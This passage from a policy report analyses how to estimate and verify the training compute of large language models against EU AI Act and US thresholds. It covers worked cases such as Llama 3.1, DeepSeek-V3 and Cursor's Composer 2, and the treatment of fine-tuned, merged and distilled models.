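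For the hardware-based estimate, *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey that its authors have since updated, lists 30.84 million H100 hours. Spread over the 16,384 chips that Meta used at most, that is about 78 days. Meta measured between 380 and 430 trillion FLOP/s per chip, depending on the stage of training. At 400 trillion:

C ≈ (30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

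This is 17% above the architecture-based figure. Attention explains some of the difference, since the detailed count by Erben and colleagues, which includes it, came to 4.06 × 10^25. The rest may be time when the chips were reserved but idle, or work other than pre-training. Breakdowns probably explain little of the difference. Meta attributed 148 interruptions to faulty chips and another 72 to the chips' memory, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures lowered utilisation by only about 1%.

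Post-training can use very little compute by comparison. Other developers built Tülu 405B on the same base model, and one stage of its fine-tuning trained it to prefer some answers to others. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training.

All these estimates are around four times the EU threshold and less than half the US one, so the choice of method makes no legal difference for this model.

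### DeepSeek-V3: active or total parameters

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. Most of the parameters belong to 256 "experts" in each of its main layers, and the network sends each token to only eight of them, plus one expert that handles every token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens. The result depends on which parameters count:

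Active: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Total: 6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The first figure is a third of the EU threshold and the second is six times the threshold.

The chip records show that the second cannot be right. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, for about 55 days. It trained mostly in 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* (2025) takes 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s as the peak speed in that format. Running at that peak without a pause, the chips could have performed

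(2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (1.5 × 10^15) ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

To reach 6 × 10^25 operations, the chips would have had to run at more than four times their maximum speed. Even at the H100's 8-bit peak of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, they would have run at only a third of the required speed.

The active-parameter figure implies a utilisation of 23%, near the bottom of the usual range. Epoch AI attributes this to traffic between chips. The experts sit on different chips, so almost every token's intermediate results must move between chips. Epoch AI calculates that sending them to the experts alone would take more than 11 of the 55 days if the chips did nothing else, and that the other transfers would take several times longer. DeepSeek avoided much of this delay by having the chips compute while they transferred data.

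That makes 23% plausible, but it does not confirm the total of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, because Epoch AI calculated the utilisation from that total. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) comes closer to an independent check. Its general formulas predict 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip hours for a model of this kind, compared with the 2.8 million chip hours DeepSeek reported for all of training. The prediction still relies on DeepSeek's own description of the model.

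The active-parameter figure still applies to DeepSeek-V3, because the European Commission offers its formula, which defines P as the "total" number of parameters, only for some dense models. A provider that used the total here would put the model far above the threshold and notify the Commission unnecessarily. Researchers already count active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does for its mixture-of-experts models. Erben and colleagues extend the principle to networks in which developers set half the parameters to zero so that chips can skip them, counting only the operations on the other half.

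DeepSeek's figure for chip time excludes earlier research and trial runs, as do the Commission's rules. Adding the later stages of training raises the total by less than 5%, to 2.788 million hours.

The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1 was a larger addition. DeepSeek did not publish the compute for this stage, so Epoch AI estimated it. DeepSeek's charts suggest about 8,000 training steps and answers averaging 4,000 tokens. Assuming 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question, as in DeepSeek's earlier work, the total is about 2.1 trillion tokens. Epoch AI counts 8 operations per active parameter per token, 4 for generating the answer and 4 for the backward pass. Generation normally takes 2, but DeepSeek's form of attention roughly doubles the work at this length. The result is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

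The batch size is the weakest part of this estimate. If DeepSeek used 512 questions per step, the figure would halve. R1 also went through a second round of reinforcement learning, about which less is known. If it took as much compute as the first, R1's total would be about 4.5 × 10^24, still under half the EU threshold, and the two rounds would make up 27% of that total, compared with 16% if only the first is counted. Erben and colleagues give 20% for R1, which is between these two shares, but their study cites Epoch AI's article, so the agreement adds little independent support.

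### Model H

Model H, the Commission's example whose chip time looked too long for its size, is very likely Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The Commission did not name the model, but the model card for Llama 3.2 1B lists the same 370,000 hours on the same type of chip.

The card gives 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (1.23 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

*UberWeb* rounds the model to a billion parameters and gets 5.4 × 10^22. The Commission's figure of 6.5 × 10^23 is about ten times higher because it assumes the chips ran at 50% utilisation. The two methods would match only if utilisation were 5%.

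Meta made the model by pruning a larger one, which means removing some of its parameters, and then training what was left to imitate the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The chip time spent running those two models probably does not explain the difference, because Meta lists it separately from the 370,000 hours, as 86,000 hours for its 1B and 3B models together.

The 3B model has 2.6 times as many parameters as the 1B model and the same limit of 9 trillion tokens, yet it took only 24% more chip time, 460,000 hours. Suppose that each model's hours consist of a fixed part and a part proportional to its size. The fixed part would then be about 314,000 hours, and the 1B model's remaining 56,000 hours would imply an ordinary utilisation of 33%. Two models are too few to test this assumption, since a straight line fits any two points. But the result suggests that the chips spent most of their time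 on something unrelated to the model's size, perhaps waiting for the larger models' stored outputs.

The difference matters because the Commission used Model H to support its 10^23 criterion, which counts only direct parameter updates. The architecture-based estimate puts Model H below that threshold, at least if the training of the larger model that Meta pruned does not count.

The Commission's assumption of 50% utilisation would have been too high for all three models. It would put Llama 3.1 405B at 5.5 × 10^25 instead of 3.8 × 10^25, and DeepSeek-V3 at 7.2 × 10^24, more than twice the architecture-based figure. Llama 3.1 405B would still be above 10^25 and DeepSeek-V3 below it, but a model with an architecture-based total of 6 × 10^24 might be moved over the threshold.

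### Other causes of disagreement

Two architecture-based estimates can also disagree. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a paper on training families of language models, lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B at 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold. The model has 32 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens, so the short formula gives 3.5 × 10^24. For OLMo 2 32B, an open research model of the same size, the paper's figure is only 13% above the short formula's result.

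The likely cause is attention, because a detailed formula will greatly overstate the total if it assumes that every training passage was the maximum length the model accepts. Most passages are much shorter, so the lower figure for Qwen2.5-32B is probably more accurate. A regulator that asks for a detailed calculation should therefore also ask for the passage lengths the developer used.

The same paper gives three totals for Google's Gemma 3 12B, which learned partly from a larger "teacher" model:

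| What the total includes | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Training Gemma 3 12B itself | 1.34 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Also running the teacher to produce its outputs | 2.46 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Also training the teacher | 5.80 × 10^24 FLOP |

The additions fit the paper's figures for Gemma 3 27B, which the paper apparently treats as the teacher. The formula here is the same throughout, but the total varies more than fourfold depending on which work is counted toward the model.

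### Models whose developers publish nothing

Most well-known commercial models are released without a training compute figure. Epoch AI keeps a database of estimates of training compute. According to its *AI Models* page, Epoch AI takes the figure from the developer's publications where it can, and otherwise calculates it from the model's design and data or from the chips used and the length of training.

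GPT-4 shows how much such an estimate depends on guesses. Erben and colleagues repeat a report that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100s, and they write that training of leading models usually lasts two to four months. Assuming 90 days at 40% utilisation:

C ≈ 25,000 × (90 × 86,400) × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is close to the outside estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 that *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists for GPT-4. But two months at 20% utilization would give 8 × 10^24, and four months at 60% would give 4.9 × 10^25. So even an outsider who knew the exact number of chips could not be certain that GPT-4 was above the EU threshold.

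Cost is weaker evidence of training compute. DeepSeek valued its chip time at $5.576 million by assuming $2 per chip-hour, while *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* puts the price at about $1.16. From the total cost alone, allowing for both prices and for utilisation between 20% and 60%, one would estimate DeepSeek-V3's training compute at anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

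Test results are another clue, because models trained with more compute tend to score better. An analyst can compare the scores of a model whose compute is undisclosed with those of models whose compute is known. This estimates the compute an average developer would have needed to reach the same scores, so it will be too high for an efficient developer and too low for a wasteful one.

Epoch AI labels its records by how uncertain they are. According to its *Changelog*, the labels have stood for 90% confidence intervals since June 2024, so about one true value in ten should lie outside the stated range. The last two columns show what each label means for the EU threshold.

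| Epoch AI's label | Possible error, up or down | Whole range above 10^25 if the estimate exceeds | Whole range below 10^25 if the estimate is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 10^26 | 10^24 |
| Speculative | Factor of 30 | 3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^23 |

Gupta and colleagues also list Anthropic's Claude 2 at 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP and Google's Gemini 1.5 at 5 × 10^25. Even with the smallest of these errors, Claude 2 could have used as much as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. Gemini 1.5 would be clearly above the threshold if its estimate were classed as Confident, but not if it were classed as Likely. These ranges are far wider than the 30% margin that the Commission allows providers, who have their own records.

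Cluster size gives at least a rough scale for the training compute of the leading models of 2025 and 2026. Erben and colleagues report that xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024 and that several companies planned larger ones for 2025. Training on all 100,000 chips for two to four months, at 20% to 60% utilisation, would use between 1 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is at or above the American threshold. This range estimates what such a cluster can do, not what any particular model used, because outsiders seldom know what share of a cluster a developer used or for how long.

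Training compute is easier to estimate for models with published weights. The 2025 models of this kind with good estimates used much less compute. R1 is estimated at about 4.5 × 10^24, *Scaling with Collapse* puts Gemma 3 27B at 3.3 × 10^24, and *UberWeb* puts Alibaba's Qwen3-8B at 1.7 × 10^24.

### Checking a declared figure

Regulators have so far relied on the numbers that developers report. Ansari found that the EU, the United States under the Biden order, and Britain with its voluntary testing all lacked an independent technical way to verify them. Erben and colleagues distinguish between a provider that declares a model but understates its compute and one that never declares the model. They suggest several checks, most of which work better against understated compute than against undeclared models.

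The simplest check is to ask for both estimates and compare them. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a provider has broken the rules. Applying this test mechanically could implicate an honest provider, since the two figures for Model H differ by almost exactly that much and nothing suggests that Meta hid anything. The test is also too lenient. A provider whose model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP could declare an architecture-based figure of 9 × 10^24, and the gap between that and its honest chip records would be less than fivefold. Because honest estimates rarely differ by more than a factor of two, it would make more sense to ask for an explanation when the gap reaches a factor of two or three, and to decide whether the provider broke the rules only after it has answered.

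A provider that lies consistently will pass this test, because both figures come from the same company. Erben and colleagues suggest deriving a third estimate from the energy used in training, which the Act requires providers to document. That helps only if the energy was metered. Meta calculated the energy use of its Llama 3.2 models from chip hours and the chips' maximum power, so converting it back into compute would only reproduce the chip hours Meta had reported.

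Cloud companies' records are better evidence because they come from someone other than the developer. But they give only an upper limit on training compute, since a customer may leave chips idle or use them for several jobs. If DeepSeek had rented its 2,048 chips, the maximum calculated from the records would have been 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. A regulator would have needed some evidence that utilisation was below about 70% to conclude that the model was under the threshold.

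The records are also hard for the EU to obtain. Erben and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so they consider a voluntary system in which providers ask their cloud company for records and submit them as proof. This would help honest providers more than it would expose dishonest ones, and it would do little for companies that own their chips, such as Meta.

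Counters inside the chips could cover those companies too. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters that track floating-point operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's internal software can access them. Tamper-resistant counters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

If a model scores much better on tests than its declared compute would predict, the regulator can ask why, but the scores don't prove that the declaration is false. Some people doubted DeepSeek-V3's figure of 3 × 10^24 FLOP because the model outperformed Llama 3 70B, which had taken about twice as much. Epoch AI attributed the difference mainly to a better design and found no sign that DeepSeek had understated its costs. The check also works poorly for the models a regulator would most want to find, because a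 developer with unusually good methods and one that hides half its compute can produce the same scores.

To find an undeclared model, officials need to know who has enough chips to train one. Erben and colleagues propose a map of large clusters, which officials could build from chip makers' sales records and public announcements, such as Meta's that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. In suspicious cases, they could also use satellite images and data on electricity use. The map would show which companies could have trained a large model, but not whether they did.

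A large training run involves many engineers, so staff at the developer or its cloud company would know if a declaration was false or missing, and could report it without the regulator needing access to any hardware. Article 87 of the Act already applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues leave it to the enforcing authority to decide whether that protection is enough.

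## Fine-tuned, merged and distilled models: when a changed model counts as a new one

A compute total belongs to a particular model, so calculating it requires deciding when a changed model counts as a new one. Developers keep training their models after release, and other companies build on models whose weights are public. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model can be modified into a new one, but the Act does not specify how large the change must be. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the answer depends on who makes the change.

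### Changes by the original provider

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. Any later work on the model by the provider, or on its behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. The provider's own changes therefore never create a new model, however much compute they use. The European Commission chose this broad reading because developers repeatedly distil, merge and compress their models, which makes it hard to separate one from another. Under the April 2025 draft, a provider could create a new model by changing its own heavily enough. In the final version, only changes by other companies can create a new model, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

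A provider therefore updates one set of documents for each model and keeps adding to one compute total. The broad reading can also help the provider, because the August 2027 deadline for models released before August 2025 applies to their whole lifecycle. A company that releases a much stronger version in 2026, built on an old pre-training run, can argue that it has until August 2027 to comply. If it had started a new pre-training run, the duties would have applied immediately.

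### Changes by another company

A downstream modifier, meaning someone other than the original provider who changes a model, becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission is firmer in its FAQ, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass one third. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) instead describes a case-by-case assessment in which passing one third generally creates a presumption. This is closer to the guidelines, and it means a modifier below one third can't be certain it has no duties.

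The threshold is relative because the compute for a given change grows with the size of the model. Take two dense models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training them on another trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP for the smaller model and 4.2 × 10^23 for the larger. A fixed limit of 10^23 would cover only the change to the larger model, although both received the same amount of new data. Measured against the original training, each change is one fifteenth:

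(6 × P × D_new) ÷ (6 × P × D_old) = D_new ÷ D_old

With ordinary fine-tuning, a modifier therefore crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original provider used. In low-rank adaptation, a common method, the modifier freezes the original parameters and trains only small added matrices. This takes about 4 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, so the modifier would need half as many tokens as the original provider to reach the threshold.

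The European Commission expects a change of this size to involve enough new data to matter for copyright and documentation. It also considers that the original provider of a systemic-risk model could not reasonably foresee how such a change would alter the risks. The Commission offers no measurements to support one third rather than a tenth or a half. The figure may be too high, since far smaller amounts of post-training can greatly improve a model, as Davidson, Denain and colleagues found in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023).

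A modifier that passes the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the modified one is presumed to be in it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the duties of that class.

Customers often fine-tune a model through the provider's online service without holding the weights, which can make it unclear who modified the model. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and control over the weights may be an important factor. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a later FAQ from the AI Office also links responsibility to how much the model was modified and who has operational control over the resulting system.

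Below one third, the guidelines do not specify who must document the change. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider remains responsible, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. But the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed. Orrick suggests contracts with reporting duties and audit rights, but these suit commercial licences better than open-source ones. A provider that restricts modification may lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models.

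Orrick also points out that the guidelines do not address small changes that add up. A company that adds 20% of the original compute in spring and another 20% in autumn passes the one-third threshold only if the two additions count together. If three companies in turn each add 30%, the final model has had 90% more training compute than the original, and perhaps none of the three is a provider.

### When the original figure is unknown

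If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use the compute threshold for that model's class instead. The modifier then becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of that threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) if the original was a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) if it was not.

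Slaughter and May describe this fallback correctly. DEKRA's *General purpose AI models and EU AI Act*, a guide from a testing company, gives the full 10^23 and 10^25, which are three times too high. The fallback applies only when the original figure is unavailable.

Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a modifier would have to add about 1.3 × 10^25 to become a provider. Training all the model's parameters on some 5.2 trillion tokens would use that much. It would take about 8.8 million H100 hours at 40% utilisation and cost about $16 million at the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed. If Meta had published nothing that allowed an estimate of the original compute, the threshold would have been 3.3 × 10^24, about a quarter as high. A company adding 5 × 10^24 would then have become a provider, though it falls below the threshold based on Llama's estimated compute.

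The difference can be larger for models outside the systemic-risk class. If the original model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 3 × 10^24 FLOP when the modifier knows that figure and about 3.3 × 10^22, a ninetieth as much, when it does not. The fallback assumes that every original model used only the minimum training compute for its class. This is cautious, but it gives modifiers a strong reason to estimate the original model's compute.

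A relative threshold also treats large modifications more leniently than new models. A company could add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to Llama 3.1 405B and stay just below the one-third threshold. If it used the same amount to train its own model, it would have to notify the Commission.

### A total above 10^25 that nobody may have to report

Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. Under the guidelines, a developer that starts from existing weights counts the compute used to train them, so the modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25, which triggers the presumption in Article 51(2). The second company has added less than the 3 × 10^24 that would make it a provider under the one-third test. The first company's total remains 9 × 10^24, because the lifecycle includes only work that it did or commissioned. If the first company had done the extra training itself, it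 would have had to notify the Commission.

There is a good argument that the second company should notify the Commission. The one-third threshold is only indicative, and the test is whether the change significantly alters the model's capabilities or systemic risk. Moving a model into the systemic-risk class looks like such a change. If the company sells the model under its own name, it is also the provider under Orrick's reading of the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules. But a company that had read the FAQ could reasonably conclude that it had no duty. Leaving the duty with the first company would be worse, because it may never hear of the extra training. The Commission could also designate the model on its own initiative if it learned of the training.

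If both tests count the same kinds of compute, this problem arises only for a narrow range of original models. For an original total B, the largest addition below the one-third test is B ÷ 3, so the combined total can pass 10^25 only if

B + B ÷ 3 > 10^25, which means B > 7.5 × 10^24

The two tests do not always count the same compute. For a model outside the systemic-risk class, the one-third test counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, while the cumulative total also includes compute used to generate private synthetic data. Suppose a company starts from a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, uses 3 × 10^24 to generate private data and 1.5 × 10^24 to train on them. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold, but only the 1.5 × 10^24 counts toward the one-third test, which is below its threshold of 2 × 10^24.

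### Merged models

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging each parameter with its counterpart. This takes almost no compute, but the European Commission counts the compute used to train all the weights that went into the merged model. A merger of two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each therefore counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

This prevents a provider from training a large model in separately counted parts. But averaging two models does not usually give the abilities that a single run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would, so the provider may have good grounds to rebut the presumption. If another company does the merging, the compute it adds is close to zero and does not meet the one-third test for either model, and it is again unclear who must notify.

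Simply averaging models' parameters usually works only if the models share a base, because parameters in the same position otherwise tend to have unrelated functions. Suppose two models share a base that took 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each was fine-tuned with another 0.5 × 10^24. Adding their totals gives 1.2 × 10^25, but that counts the base twice. Counting every operation once gives 6.5 × 10^24, well below the EU's 10^25 threshold.

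The guidelines do not address merging models that share a base. Counting the base once is the better reading, because the Act refers to the computation used for training and the base run happened only once. Double counting would also give absurd results for the common technique of averaging several saved versions from the same run. A developer that averaged the last ten versions from a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would have to report almost 2 × 10^25.

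### Distilled models

Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of another, the parent. The Commission leaves the parent's training out of the student's cumulative total but counts the compute used to generate private data with it. What counts therefore depends on whether a developer reuses a model's weights or its outputs:

| What the new model takes from the older one | Is the older model's training counted? | Is running the older model counted? |
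|---|---|---|
| Weights, through further training, pruning or merging | Yes | Not needed to copy the weights |
| Outputs that are not publicly accessible | No | Yes |
| Publicly accessible outputs | No | No |

This approach supports the middle of the previous section's three totals for Gemma 3 12B, 2.46 × 10^24 FLOP, which includes running the teacher but not training it. Llama 3.2 1B involved both kinds of reuse, so its cumulative total would include the compute used to train the model Meta pruned, but not the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter model that served only as a teacher.

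The European Commission gives no reason for excluding the compute used to train the parent. One practical reason is that a company may not know how much compute another developer used to train the parent. Including that compute would also put every model distilled from a very large one in the systemic-risk class, even a model with a billion parameters and modest abilities.

The main objection is that a student can acquire much of an expensive parent's ability for little counted compute. Suppose a company trains a parent with 200 billion parameters, using 10^26 FLOP, and never releases it. It has the parent write 10 trillion tokens and trains a student with 30 billion parameters on them:

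Writing: 2 × (200 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

Training: 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The student's total is 5.8 × 10^24, so it does not trigger notification.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as placed on the EU market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product it supplies to others. Using a parent model to write the training data for a commercial student model might qualify, in which case the company would have to notify the Commission about the parent. The guidelines also list distillation among the techniques that make a provider's models hard to separate. If the student belongs to the parent's lifecycle, it would share the parent's classification, and there would be little point in excluding the parent's compute from the student's total. The Commission does not explain how this exclusion fits with its broad definition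 of a lifecycle.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In July 2025 the Commission thought that few modifications would yet meet the one-third criterion, and described it as mainly forward-looking. Eight months later Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, released Composer 2, which seems to have exceeded it. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users found signs that the model came from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Cursor confirmed it. Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base. If so, the modification used about three times the base model's compute, or nine times the one-third threshold.

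Cursor added about three times the compute used to train the base model, which is nine times the threshold of one third of the base model's compute. Composer 2.5 starts from the same version of Kimi K2.5, and Cursor says it contributed 85% of the total compute. That is about 5.7 times the base model's compute, or 17 times the threshold.

Cursor had an interest in stressing its own contribution, having just faced criticism for not crediting Moonshot. But Composer 2 passes the test as long as the base accounts for less than three-quarters of the total, so the conclusion does not require precise figures. How one counts reinforcement learning also matters little, because even if only parameter updates count, they would need to make up only a ninth of Cursor's compute. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pre-training on mostly code, followed by large-scale reinforcement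 learning that updated all the parameters.

It is less certain that Composer 2 also passes 10^25, because Robinson gave a share of the compute and not a total. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token. Composer 2 would reach 10^25 if training Kimi K2.5 took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which corresponds to about 13 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a model of similar design, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. If Kimi K2.5 used the same amount, the totals would be about 1.1 × 10^25 for Composer 2 and 1.9 × 10^25 for Composer 2.5. Kimi K2.5 itself would need about 52 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Cursor's further training may therefore have moved the model into the systemic-risk class.

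Cursor could reply that Composer 2 is no longer general-purpose, because it trained the model specifically for coding. Its test results show a large but uneven change:

| Test, run with Cursor's own software | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench, Cursor's internal coding test | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench, tasks in a computer's command line | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, software repairs | 65.1 | 73.7 |

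The largest gain is on a test that Cursor designed around its own engineers' work. Moonshot, using its own software, had reported a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, almost the same as Composer 2's score. All three tests measure programming, so they do not show whether the model's other abilities changed.

The case also shows that the one-third test depends on disclosure. Cursor did not mention Kimi at launch, and Dataconomy reported that co-founder Aman Sanger later called this a miss. An official who did not know the model was built on Kimi could not have applied the test. The test may not be needed for Cursor's next model, since *Introducing Composer 2.5* announced a larger one trained from scratch.

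### Measuring behaviour instead of compute

Compute measures how much work went into a change, but not how much the model changed. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) proposed testing how differently the original and modified models behave. They considered borrowing the Act's definition of a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system, but that definition relies on the system's intended purpose, which a general-purpose model does not have.

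Their preferred method gives each model a level in four broad areas of cognitive ability and adds up the differences. If the original scores 3, 3, 2 and 4 and the modified version 3, 4, 2 and 4.5, the distance is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The modified version would count as a new model if the distance exceeded some limit. Distances from successive changes add up as long as each ability keeps changing in the same direction. This would help with the small, repeated modifications that the guidelines leave open, though a later change that reversed an earlier one would reduce the distance.

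The alternative compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, corrects for the agreement one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree on about 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ 3 ≈ 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.71. A score of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree only as often as independent models would. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.

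The two methods can give different results, because a modified model may keep the same level of ability while getting different questions right. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare ability levels because the Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth. But a model that improves at only a few tasks would then not count as new, so Composer 2 could fail this test if its gains are confined to coding, even though it passes the compute test by a wide margin. CAPA can detect narrower changes, but its developers had not tested their extension of it beyond multiple-choice questions, and coding tasks are seldom multiple-choice.

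Pacchiardi and colleagues list compute as a possible proxy for behavioural change, alongside cost, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the alteration. They warn that the relationship between compute and behavioural change depends on how the model is modified, and that removing knowledge from a model is much easier than adding it. Storing a model's weights with fewer bits can change its behaviour without any training, so a compute test would not detect the change. A short round of fine-tuning that removed a model's safeguards would also use far less than one third of the original model's training compute.

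Pacchiardi and colleagues propose checking each common method of modifying a model by experiment. For example, researchers could reduce several language models to 8-, 6- and 4-bit weights, measure how much their abilities change, and set a limit on the proxy only if it predicts the change well. They did not run this experiment themselves or collect any other data. They also set no limit for either behavioural measure, because they regard that as a policy decision.

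They also don't estimate the cost of testing, saying only that it may be "moderately burdensome". Some of the results could come from the tests they and their colleagues propose for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. But a modifier could test the new model only after finishing it, whereas it can compare planned compute with the original model's total before training starts.

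## What became of 10^26 in US state law

The threshold of 10^26 operations outlived Executive Order 14110 because states copied it. California's legislature was first, passing SB 1047 in 2024. The bill drew on concepts from the order, according to Inside Global Tech. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but signed another bill with the same threshold a year later. New York and Illinois then adopted California's wording.

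### SB 1047

SB 1047 applied to "covered models", which an early version defined as AI models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and models reasonably expected to perform about as well, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047*. The version that reached Newsom required both 10^26 operations and a cost of at least $100 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

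In 2024, a model that met the compute condition would usually have met the cost condition too, because 10^26 operations cost about $125 million at the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed and 40% utilisation. But if a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, $100 million pays for about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 2026 and 3.2 × 10^26 in 2028. The cost condition would therefore have worked like a compute threshold that rises as chips get cheaper. This would have kept small companies outside the law as large training runs became affordable, but it would also have excluded increasingly capable models.

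The bill also covered derivative models if another company spent at least $10 million developing or modifying the original. This threshold was the same for every original model, whereas the European Commission's later rule for modified models sets the threshold at a fraction of the original's compute.

In *SB 1047*, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed letting a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, update the definition of a covered model from 2027. The final version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gave this task to the Government Operations Agency, which was to issue new regulations each year. The agency could then have changed the 10^26 threshold without another vote in the legislature.

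### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to using cost and computation to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the covered ones, or more so, and that a law limited to the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them.

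Newsom was right that a compute threshold misses dangerous small models. That is a reason to add rules for small models, but it doesn't show that large ones need none. He preferred to look at how a system is used, which suits hiring software better than the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because a person who wants help with a weapon can ask an ordinary chatbot, whatever use its developer intended. The blogger thezvi made a similar argument in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, describing a choice between requiring developers to build the most capable models safely and letting them build such models unsafely, then restricting the models afterwards.

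In his veto message, Newsom asked for rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He promised to work with the legislature on them but proposed no other test.

### One definition in three states

The result was SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". It defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

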